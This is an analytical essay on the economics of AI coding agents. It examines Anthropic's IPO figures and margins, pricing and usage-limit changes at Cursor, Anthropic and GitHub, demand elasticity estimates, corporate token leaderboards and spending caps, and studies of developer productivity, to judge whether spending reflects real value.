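The figures in Anthropic's prospectus contrast sharply with Altman's remark. Its spending on computing and infrastructure fell from 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% in the first half of 2026, The Indian Express reports. Most of that computing was for training and research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, on revenue of $16.29 billion, and estimates an upper limit for the cost of free access. The table also includes 2024 figures from The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap*, which relays a report by The Information.

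| Period | Revenue left after serving paying customers | Cost of free access as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | −94% | about 15% |
| First half of 2025 | 12% | at most 10% |
| First half of 2026 | 85% | at most 4% |

In 2024, Anthropic spent $1.94 on serving its paying customers for each dollar they paid. By early 2026, it was spending about 15 cents. Its operating loss, which includes research, fell from $1.84 per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 4 cents a year later. Revenue grew fourteenfold over the same period, so demand for Claude evidently did not depend on investors covering a large share of the cost. This does not show that demand would hold up if prices rose, because Anthropic closed most of the gap by getting more revenue from each dollar of computing, without customers having to pay more for the same work. It says it cut prices in September 2026 "while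 preserving our margins".

Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*). The profit was $974 million, followed by an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Neither result is a good measure of whether customers pay enough to cover the cost of serving them. The second-quarter result benefited from a temporary discount from SpaceX, which rents computing capacity to Anthropic and disclosed in a filing that it had charged a reduced rate in May and June (Analytics Drift). Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* presumes that the end of the discount contributed to the third-quarter loss.

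Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on short-term computing contracts and a non-cash charge. It spent $5 billion on the short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than long-term ones. If long-term contracts had supplied the same capacity for 12% less, the loss would have disappeared. The non-cash charge was $2 billion, for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without it, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

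Whether Anthropic sells below cost also depends on which costs a price should cover. The finance newsletter OnlyCFO points out that the filing counts model development as research, not as a cost of serving customers. Most software companies do the same, but their products last for years. Models released in the previous six months supplied over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so it has to keep paying to develop new ones to maintain its sales. Counting half of research and development as a cost of serving customers would lower the gross margin for the first half of 2026 from 85% to about 55.5%, and counting all of it would lower it to about 26%. OnlyCFO chose one half arbitrarily, to show how sensitive the margin is to this choice. Revenue covered the cost of the service under all three definitions.

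### What the totals leave unknown about coding plans

The 85% is an average across all customers. Anthropic does not give a separate margin for subscriptions or for Claude Code users on flat-rate plans, but its published totals imply a gross margin of at least 26% for subscriptions as a group. Subscriptions brought in $3.22 billion in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving all its paying customers. The 26% assumes that subscribers accounted for that entire serving cost. If they accounted for half of it, the margin would have been 63%.

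This limit depends on how Anthropic divides its costs. The company describes its computing capacity as a single resource shared by all workloads, and does not disclose how it splits the cost between customers and research. Subscriptions as a whole are unlikely to have lost money, because the true cost of serving customers would have to be at least 35% higher than the reported figure, and subscribers would have to account for all of it.

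Individual coding plans could still lose money. If Anthropic counts Enterprise seat fees as subscription revenue and metered use separately, those fees add revenue at almost no cost and could hide losses on Pro and Max.

If serving a subscriber costs Anthropic 15 cents for every dollar that her use would cost at developers' rates, a $20 plan loses money on anyone who uses more than about $130 worth a month at those rates, and a $200 plan on anyone who uses more than about $1,300 worth. The heaviest 5% of Claude Code users on Enterprise plans spent about $1,500 each. A $200 subscriber who used that much, and stayed within her plan's limits, would cost about $225 to serve, so Anthropic would lose about $25 on her. The 15 cents is an average for the whole company and could be well off for coding, but it suggests that the subsidy to such a user is much smaller than the $1,300 difference between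 her subscription and developers' prices.

A company that runs its own model could profit from a plan that would lose money for a company that buys access to that model. Cursor's $200 plan reportedly includes $400 of model use. If a subscriber used all of it on models that Cursor buys at full price, Cursor would lose $200. Anthropic could provide the same $400 of use for about $60. Large volume discounts would reduce Cursor's loss, but Cursor would still have a stronger reason than Anthropic to raise prices or limit use.

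No company has published both how much each plan's subscribers use and how much of its serving cost is due to them. Until one does, analysts cannot say how many flat-rate agent users would stay if each had to pay the cost of serving them.

### Limits, meters and refunds

Several sellers of coding agents raised prices or limited use in 2025 and 2026. None appears to have published cancellation rates from before and after the change, so the evidence on how customers responded is indirect.

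Cursor's change was the most abrupt. Its $20 Pro plan used to include 500 fast requests a month, however much computing each one needed. In June 2025 it switched to $20 of model use at the model developers' rates. Many subscribers used this up faster than they expected and incurred extra charges. In early July the company apologised and offered refunds. The refunded charges should not count as evidence of willingness to pay, because these customers did not know what they were agreeing to.

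The new plan raised the price of long agent runs in particular. Under the old plan, a long run and a short question could both count as one request, even though the run used more tokens. Cursor's autocomplete stayed outside the limit, so programmers who used the agent only because long tasks were cheap had a reason to go back to autocomplete. In Cursor's counts, usage instead shifted towards the agent between March 2025 and February 2026, although better models could have outweighed the effect of the higher price.

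Cursor's revenue kept growing too. Its run rate was over $500 million in June 2025, and The Information puts it at $1 billion in November and $2.7 billion the following spring. This growth is limited evidence that customers accepted the higher prices, because revenue can rise even as customers leave. If the average bill doubled and a third of customers left, revenue would still rise by a third. Cursor's margin was also still negative seven months after the change, so the customers who stayed had not yet faced a price that covered the cost of serving them.

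Anthropic kept its monthly prices but added weekly usage limits to its paid plans at the end of August 2025, on top of the existing limits for each five-hour period. It expected the new limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. For them, the change worked like a steep price rise, since they had to use the service less, move to a bigger plan or pay for the extra use. Subscription revenue in the first half of 2026 was still about four times that of the whole of 2025, so the limits evidently did not drive away subscribers in general, but most subscribers were not expected to notice them. A better test would compare subscribers whose earlier use was just above the new limit with those just below it. If both groups cancelled at the same rate, the tasks lost to the limit were probably not worth much.

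Limits on use may also be a sign that the price was below what some buyers would pay, which is different from being below cost. Anthropic has told investors that customers want more computing than it can supply (Tom's Hardware), and a seller in that position could ordinarily charge more without losing sales. The argument is much stronger for metered customers than for subscribers, who would want extra tasks at no charge even if they placed little value on them. Anthropic also had a reason to overstate demand, since it made the claim in a document meant to sell shares.

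In 2026 Anthropic planned to bill unattended use, such as scripts that run Claude with nobody at the keyboard, separately from interactive use. Of all these changes, this one would come closest to putting a price on autonomy, because subscribers could use the same model both ways. A subscriber who paid for unattended work that she could have done interactively would show that the autonomy was worth at least the extra charge to her. The plan alone shows only what Anthropic wanted to charge for. The company also did not separate the two kinds of use in every product, since unattended work by Duet counted against the ordinary allowance during its trial.

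GitHub Copilot's pricing shows how the unit of sale can change the incentive to delegate whole tasks to an agent. In June 2025 GitHub began charging 4 cents for each "premium request" beyond a monthly allowance. When Copilot worked as an agent, the user's instruction counted as a request but the steps that followed did not. A programmer could therefore save money by giving one broad instruction instead of ten narrow ones. In 2026 GitHub announced a move to charging by the token, which makes a long run cost more than a short one. Developers who had delegated whole tasks mainly because the extra steps were free would probably go back to smaller requests. GitHub could check this by comparing the number of steps per instruction before and after the change.

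Businesses that paid by the token from the start saw their bills grow even though rates stayed the same or fell, and by June 2026 they were complaining. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes corporate America as entering a phase of "sticker shock" and quotes Altman calling concern about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far". It also cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, in which 40% reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%.

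Spending did not fall after these complaints, at least at first. Anthropic's revenue kept rising in the following quarter, but more slowly, perhaps partly because customers resisted high bills. Customers' willingness to keep paying is better evidence of what the product is worth to them than their complaints are. Some, though, may have been waiting for a contract to end. The Indian Express notes that some large customers have committed to spending a minimum amount over one or more years. Those customers could not have immediately cut their spending below that minimum.

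### Estimates of how use responds to price

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1%. Two studies have estimated it for language models, and their results differ widely.

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used records from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud service to estimate price elasticity, which measures how strongly use responds to price. Their preliminary short-run estimates are just above one. At exactly one, total spending barely changes when the price does, because customers make up for a lower price by using more. They conclude that there is little scope for the Jevons paradox, in which people consume more of a resource in total when it becomes cheaper to use. *State of AI* found a much weaker relationship, in which a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more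 use, an elasticity of about 0.06.

These estimates imply very different effects of subsidies on use. In the quarter ending in January 2026, Cursor would have needed to charge 23% more per unit of use to cover its direct costs. A price increase of that size would reduce use by about 20% if the elasticity were 1.1, but by only about 1% if it were 0.06.

The smaller estimate is probably too low to use in this way because it compares different models. Better models tend to cost more and also attract more use, which hides the effect of price. For example, if two models differed only in price, the cheaper one might get twice the use. If the expensive one then improved until it was equally popular, comparing the two would suggest that buyers ignore price, even though they would still prefer to pay less.

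The larger estimate could be too high for a different reason. OpenRouter is designed to let developers switch models easily. If the price of one model rises and they move their agents to another, use of the first model falls even though nobody delegates less. Total agent use should therefore fall less after a general price rise than use of a single model falls when only its price rises. Habit also makes use less sensitive to price. *State of AI* found that about 40% of the users who adopted Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still using it in their fifth month, a much higher share than for later groups. The paper suggests that these models were the first to solve a particular problem for those users, who then built their systems around them.

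Neither estimate is specific to agents. *State of AI* does document a shift towards them. Programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than half by late that year, and the average request became about four times as long. But its price comparison covers models in general, and a model's price per token is the same whether it is answering a question or working as an agent. The people who pay OpenRouter are also often app developers, whose own customers may pay a flat monthly fee and never see token prices.

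Researchers could use OpenRouter's data to estimate a separate figure for agents, because the service publishes which apps use each model. An earlier study, *Demand for LLMs* (2025), used these records, but they covered only apps that were among a model's top 20 and allowed their use to be public. When a model's price changes, a researcher could compare how much coding agents and chat apps change their use of it. If agents cut back less, that would suggest their users value the next task more relative to its cost. However, agents use so many more tokens per task that a 10% price increase adds far more to the cost of a task for an agent than for a chat app.

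The price of a given level of intelligence has dropped roughly a thousandfold, according to Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis in a later version of their paper, and open-source models cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones. Yet the average price that customers paid per token stayed fairly flat, as Fradkin reported in a 2025 talk (Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025)). Customers as a group kept moving to better models at about the old price. Some of the growth in agent spending may therefore reflect demand for more capable models rather than for autonomy.

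## Buying driven by mandates, publicity and investor money

A customer may pay the full cost of an agent for reasons other than what it does. In a large company, an executive decides to buy the agent, engineers use it and shareholders bear the cost. In a start-up, the money usually comes from investors, who may wait years for a return. A purchase is the best evidence of a product's value when the same person pays for it, uses it and judges the result. Michael Burry, the investor behind "The Big Short", thinks much of the heaviest corporate use of AI in 2026 had little to do with its value. The Week's *Tokenmaxxing* quotes him calling it "quota-driven, leaderboard-driven, management-mandated overconsumption".

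### Orders, rankings and other people's money

An executive who orders her staff to use agents shows her own willingness to pay, based on what she expects agents to do. She may also be paying to avoid a risk. Cohen (2026), in *Our AI agent experience*, urges companies not to ration AI because they can recover from overspending in the next quarter but can't recover from being left behind. Suppose managers see a 10% chance that agents will transform their industry, and expect that being a year late would then cost them $50 million. A year's practice would be worth up to $5 million to them, even if the agents produced nothing useful. This demand is real, but it could disappear once the managers stop worrying.

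Ranking staff by token use gives them a reason, unrelated to the work, to run agents. Suppose a task uses $5 of tokens and is worth $1 to their employer. An engineer would normally skip it. If she thinks a high ranking protects her job, she runs it, and the AI company records $5 of revenue.

Start-ups can spend heavily on agents before any customer has paid for the result. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) cites data from Ramp, an expense management company, showing that the businesses keenest on AI spent about $7,500 per employee per month. At that rate, a start-up with 20 employees would spend $1.8 million a year, or 9% of a $20 million funding round. According to Inc. Russia, venture-backed companies account for most of the current growth in token spending. A useful test would be whether start-ups running out of cash cut agents before or after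 other costs.

A mandate can also correct a valuation that is too low. In *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026), Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, says that most people will not try something new without an incentive. If an agent becomes useful only after months of practice, staff may give up too soon without a mandate.

### Leaderboards and spending targets

The best-known leaderboard was at Meta. Munis (2026) reports that an employee built it independently, called it "Claudeonomics", and gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend". It covered more than 85,000 staff, who used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, puts the cost at $900 million at Anthropic's list prices and suggests that Meta paid at least $100 million after discounts. The $900 million figure is probably far too high, because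 it assumes an average of $15 per million tokens, and agents read many more tokens than they write, and the tokens they read are cheap. If Meta had spent $100 million entirely on Claude, that would be about 6% of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the first quarter of 2026.

Engineers at Meta told Gergely that colleagues near the top of the leaderboard were producing throwaway work. One engineer suspected that the company wanted to train its own coding model on records of people using agents. If so, Meta was buying training data, which few other customers need. Meta took the leaderboard down in April, after press reports about it.

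Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and tracked their token use on leaderboards. The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* cites a Financial Times report that staff ran unnecessary tasks on MeshClaw, an in-house tool for creating agents. Amazon said the numbers did not affect performance reviews, but some employees believed that managers looked at them. Fortune (2026) reports that senior vice-president Dave Treadwell asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon had scrapped the ranking by mid-June.

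At Microsoft, which also had a leaderboard, an engineer told Gergely that he inflated his usage numbers to avoid appearing to use too little AI. He asked the AI questions the documentation already answered and had it build prototypes he meant to throw away. He also gave agents work he knew he could do faster by hand, so a researcher who saw only his usage records would wrongly conclude that he preferred to delegate.

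Salesforce set a minimum for its engineers' spending on AI coding tools. A widget on their computers showed the minimum and how much they had spent. At one point the minimum was $100 a month on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor, so if an engineer spent $170 a month, that mainly shows she knew the target. Some engineers looked up their colleagues' spending and aimed slightly above the average.

Shopify's experience was better, although its managers also considered AI use in performance reviews, according to Deccan Herald's *Tokenmaxxing*. It started a leaderboard in 2025 and later renamed it a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. Its head of engineering asks the heaviest users what they are working on. If someone's spending suddenly jumps, the company can cut them off until they confirm that they meant it, and this has caught runaway agents. Spending that passes such checks is better evidence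 of value.

It is unclear how common wasteful rankings were. Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026), in *TokenBudgeting*, spoke to over 50 business customers and concluded that the reports about Meta and Uber were overstated and reflected poor incentives not found at the other companies. They reached these customers through Slack, by phone and at a conference held by the software company Databricks, so the sample was not random.

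The timing of Anthropic's revenue also suggests that leaderboards were not the main source of demand. Meta's ranking was gone by the end of April and Amazon's by mid-June, yet Anthropic's revenue was 47% higher in the third quarter than in the second. Other companies may have kept their targets, but the growth did not depend on the two best-known rankings.

### Overspent budgets and caps

Uber also ranked its staff by AI use, according to People Matters' *Uber imposes $1,500 monthly AI spending limit on employees amid rising costs*. By April it had used up its entire 2026 AI budget. It then limited each employee to $1,500 a month per agentic coding tool, though employees can request more, according to Lung's (2026) *Uber caps staff use of AI coding tools after blowing its budget*. The limit is generous, since $1,500 is roughly what the top 5% of Claude Code users on Enterprise plans spent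 in the third quarter.

In one quarter, 25% of Uber's code commits came through Claude Code, but Andrew Macdonald, the company's chief operating officer, could not connect this to more useful features for customers. "That link is not there yet," he said, as quoted in Mint's *Uber's AI bill got so high*.

Uber kept buying anyway. Mills (2026) reports in *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* that Uber's weekly agent requests in August were 9.4 times their February level, while its total AI spending had been stable since April. The company sent easier tasks to cheaper models, limited the length of sessions and showed engineers the running cost of their work. The cost of 1,000 requests to the same model fell by nearly 34% from its April peak. If that saving had applied to every request, the same spending would have paid for about 50% more requests.

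Uber's spending after April is better evidence of its willingness to pay than its spending before. By then its managers had seen the bill and doubted the results. They could have cut spending sharply, but they held it steady and tried to get more for the money. They may still have been paying partly for the chance of a later benefit.

Other companies went further. Microsoft told its own staff to stop using Claude Code by June 30 and move to GitHub Copilot's command-line tool, according to Mint. Microsoft owns GitHub, so the switch is weak evidence of demand for autonomy. In August it also cut employees' token spending limits, according to Business Standard's *Enterprises face a reckoning in their AI costs*. Apple lowered its daily limit from $300 to $200 and planned to reduce it to $100. Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping* specifies that the $200 limit applies to engineers.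 An engineer could still spend $4,200 over a month of 21 working days, though Apple has not disclosed how many come close.

Some caps ended poor-value uses of AI. The marketing agency Roast has limited its staff's AI use since March, and its head of innovation told Digiday that some staff had stopped using AI for repetitive tasks that ordinary software does better. But 张 reports in *从"Token竞赛"到"Token节流"* that Databricks sets no limit for its engineers, and that the software company Box never had a leaderboard.

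### One company's order to double output

Budget overruns and caps don't show whether the agents increased output. The most detailed evidence on that comes from a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. During the study, the average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

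Not all of the increase was due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after she started using Cursor or Claude Code with the change among colleagues whose use of AI did not change in the same months. For example, if her output rises by 30% while theirs rises by 10%, the estimated effect of AI is 1.30 ÷ 1.10, or about 18%. Their main model has this form:

*log(monthly pull requests) = developer's usual level + effect of the month + 0.11 if she uses AI + 0.025 × log(1 + lines of code AI has written for her so far)*

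The 0.11 is an immediate gain of about 12%. At the level of use reached in April 2026, the last term adds about 0.27, for a total of 0.38. Because the scale is logarithmic, this means output is multiplied by 1.46, which is He and colleagues' main estimate. They trust the last term less, because productive developers would build up more AI-written code even if it did not make them more productive. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give average effects of 14% and 18%, though the 18% estimate was not statistically significant. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

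The mandate itself seems to have had little effect. Output rose by only about 10% around the date of the announcement, and 113 of the 564 developers in the main analysis never used either tool. The gains came after individual developers started using AI, and they grew for at least nine months. This supports Luria's argument that people may need a push to start, since an engineer who stopped after a month would have seen only a small benefit.

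A target for pull requests also gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. That doesn't seem to have happened, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Code reviewers took on much of the extra work. Each handled about twice as many pull requests, and the share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%. The company did not have to undo changes more often, but this measure would miss defects that nobody had noticed yet.

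Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold. The agents could still be worth buying, because spending started from almost nothing. If an engineer costs $180,000 a year, or $15,000 a month, $856 is worth paying as long as AI makes her work about 6% more valuable, not counting the extra reviewing. The additional pull requests could therefore be worth much less than the usual ones and still justify the spending.

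He and colleagues regard the result as an upper bound on the typical gain, because the company was enthusiastic about AI, set no limit on tokens and had many new projects. In its older code, the gain was only about 12% and not statistically significant. The study did not assign the tools at random, and it cannot separate the value of autonomy from that of better models, which came out while developers' use of AI was growing.

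### Code that few people use

The GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues, described earlier, measures output closer to the customer than pull request counts, which can rise without customers getting more software. The researchers drew their comparison group from a year earlier to avoid including people who were privately using AI, and matched developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks. As a check, they applied the same method to coding tools without AI.

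For developers who adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and unattended agents, the estimated effects shrink at each stage:

| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues then looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. A growing share of new apps failed to reach a modest audience. The extra apps may be low quality, or people may need longer to find them.

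The developers in this study chose whether to adopt AI, as did those at He and colleagues' company, so developers who expected to be busy may have been more likely to start using it. The researchers could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. The study also excludes software that companies build for their own use, such as a tool for 30 employees, which can be valuable without appearing in a marketplace. This omission matters because businesses account for most agent revenue.

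### Large customers and circular money

Five unnamed customers supplied roughly 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to the journalists Muppidi and Hirsch. That is about $8.3 billion, or an average of $1.7 billion each. Payments from a customer that sells a coding tool built on Claude would reflect the choices of many programmers, while payments from a company whose chief executive ordered everyone to use AI may reflect one person's decision.

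Some of Anthropic's customers may also own part of it. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in the company and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, and Google has committed up to $40 billion, Daily Sabah reports. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's computing and about $114.5 billion on Google's. Both companies also resell Claude. Critics call such arrangements circular, because money that a company invests can return to it as revenue. This may overstate demand for agents, depending on which payment is counted. The table uses Amazon as an example.

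| Payment | Where it appears | Does it overstate demand for agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon buys shares in Anthropic | Anthropic's funding, not its revenue | Not directly, but it can pay for prices below cost |
| Anthropic rents computing from Amazon | Amazon's revenue | No, though it can overstate demand for computing |
| A bank buys Claude through Amazon | Anthropic's revenue | No, the bank is paying with its own money |
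| Amazon buys Claude for its own staff | Anthropic's revenue | Yes, if it would buy less from a company it did not own part of |

Only the last of these payments could directly inflate agent revenue, and a shareholder has a reason to overbuy. Before its share sale, Anthropic expected a valuation of up to $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). That was about 25 times its estimated annualised revenue. If that ratio held, a shareholder with a 10% stake would gain $2.50 in share value for each extra dollar it spent on Claude per year. Roytburg reports that the rise in Anthropic's valuation made up nearly half of Amazon's profits in one set of results. There is no public evidence that Amazon or Google bought Claude to raise the value of their shares in Anthropic, and investors would probably pay less for those shares if they thought Anthropic's owners were propping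 up its sales.

Circular money could exaggerate the demand for agents, but it can't account for most of it. Even if the five largest customers were all shareholders with no real use for Claude, the others would have paid about $24.9 billion in nine months, more than five times Anthropic's revenue for all of 2025. The number of customers spending over $100,000 a year also grew from 950 to 11,900 in about a year, according to Tully.

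### Anthropic's own use of Claude

Anthropic is also a heavy user of its own agents. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the company valued this use at customer prices and found that it had exceeded monthly personnel expenses since April 2026. The value rose more than 250-fold between January and September. Readers could easily conclude from these figures that Anthropic had chosen to spend more on agents than on people.

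But Anthropic did not actually pay those prices. Serving its customers cost it about 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. If serving its staff costs the same, $100 million of internal use costs it about $15 million. The personnel figure also leaves out pay in shares, which makes it easier to exceed. Some of the work, such as generating training data and testing new models, has no equivalent at most companies.

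The internal use may still have cost Anthropic sales, since the company says that customers want more than it can supply. If managers knowingly gave up those sales, they placed a high value on what their engineers did with Claude. But Anthropic doesn't publish how it divides computing between staff and customers, or what sales it turned away. A payment by an outside employer is much easier to interpret. Max Linder, a software engineer in Stockholm, says in the Deccan Herald article that he probably spends more than his salary on Claude, and his employer pays the bill.

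### How long to watch renewals

The strongest argument against the hype explanation is that customers have kept buying after seeing the bill. Anthropic's existing business customers were spending about nine times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Buyers have also started to ask what they get for the money. In October Anthropic introduced shared team budgets and reports that show a company what each kind of work costs and what it produced (*Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise*, 2026). A seller would have little reason to build these if its customers did not care about value. But the reports also include recommendations for spreading the use of Claude, so they help Anthropic sell more of it.

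Independent data suggest that buyers have become more careful without giving up on AI. According to IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills*, Ramp's figures show that business spending on AI slowed in late 2026 while the number of tokens used kept growing. Ramp's lead economist attributes the difference mostly to price competition between the makers of the strongest models. More businesses were also switching regularly between suppliers, which suggests that they were thinking about cost rather than trying to climb a leaderboard.

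None of this evidence is conclusive yet. The ninefold increase compares two quarters with the leaderboard craze in between, so it can't show what the same customers will spend now that the craze has passed. A company that signed a one-year contract in spring 2026 will first renew in spring 2027. It may renew out of the same fear of being left behind. Its staff may also have only recently become good at using agents, since the developers in He and colleagues' study needed about nine months to double their output. By the second renewal, in spring 2028, the company will have had a full year with experienced staff and a budget based on actual bills.

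Two annual renewals are a reasonable minimum for judging why customers bought agents. Customers who pay by usage can leave at any time, so their spending through 2027 will provide earlier evidence. The most informative customers will be those that dropped a leaderboard or usage target. If they still delegate as much work to agents per engineer after two renewals, without a large fall in price, publicity and pressure from managers were probably not their main reasons for buying. For start-ups, the evidence must also cover a period when investors' money is hard to get.

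### Two percent of engineering costs

Renewals are also weak evidence when the bill is too small to worry about. Jellyfish estimates that coding agents account for about 2% of engineering costs, which is about $300 a month for an engineer who costs $180,000 a year. The agent pays for itself if it raises her output by about 2%, far less than most companies could detect, so a manager could renew for years without knowing whether it had helped.

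The tenfold rise since January has made the bill harder to ignore. Jellyfish's chief research scientist, Nicholas Arcolano, noted that 2% was still a small share but that most finance chiefs had not planned for such growth, according to Inc. Russia. Large companies can run up a noticeable bill even when they spend much less per person. In ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026), a Bain consultant said that some of her clients have 20,000 developers. Spending $200 a month on each would total $48 million a year, enough to attract attention even if nobody can measure the benefit.

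The heaviest spenders need a much larger gain in output than the average buyer to justify what they pay. The $856 a month at He and colleagues' company is nearly 6% of the cost of a $180,000 engineer. Ramp reports that the heaviest spenders pay $7,500 a month, which is half the cost of that engineer, so an agent would have to raise an engineer's output by about 50% to be worth the money. If established companies renewed at that level using their own revenue, it would be hard to attribute the spending to hype.

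Most companies would face a comparable decision only if average spending grew tenfold again, to 20% of engineering costs. To justify the spending, agents would then have to raise output by about a quarter compared with using none. A company could check for a gain of that size by giving agents to some teams a few months before others, and a finance chief would have good reason to insist on such a test.
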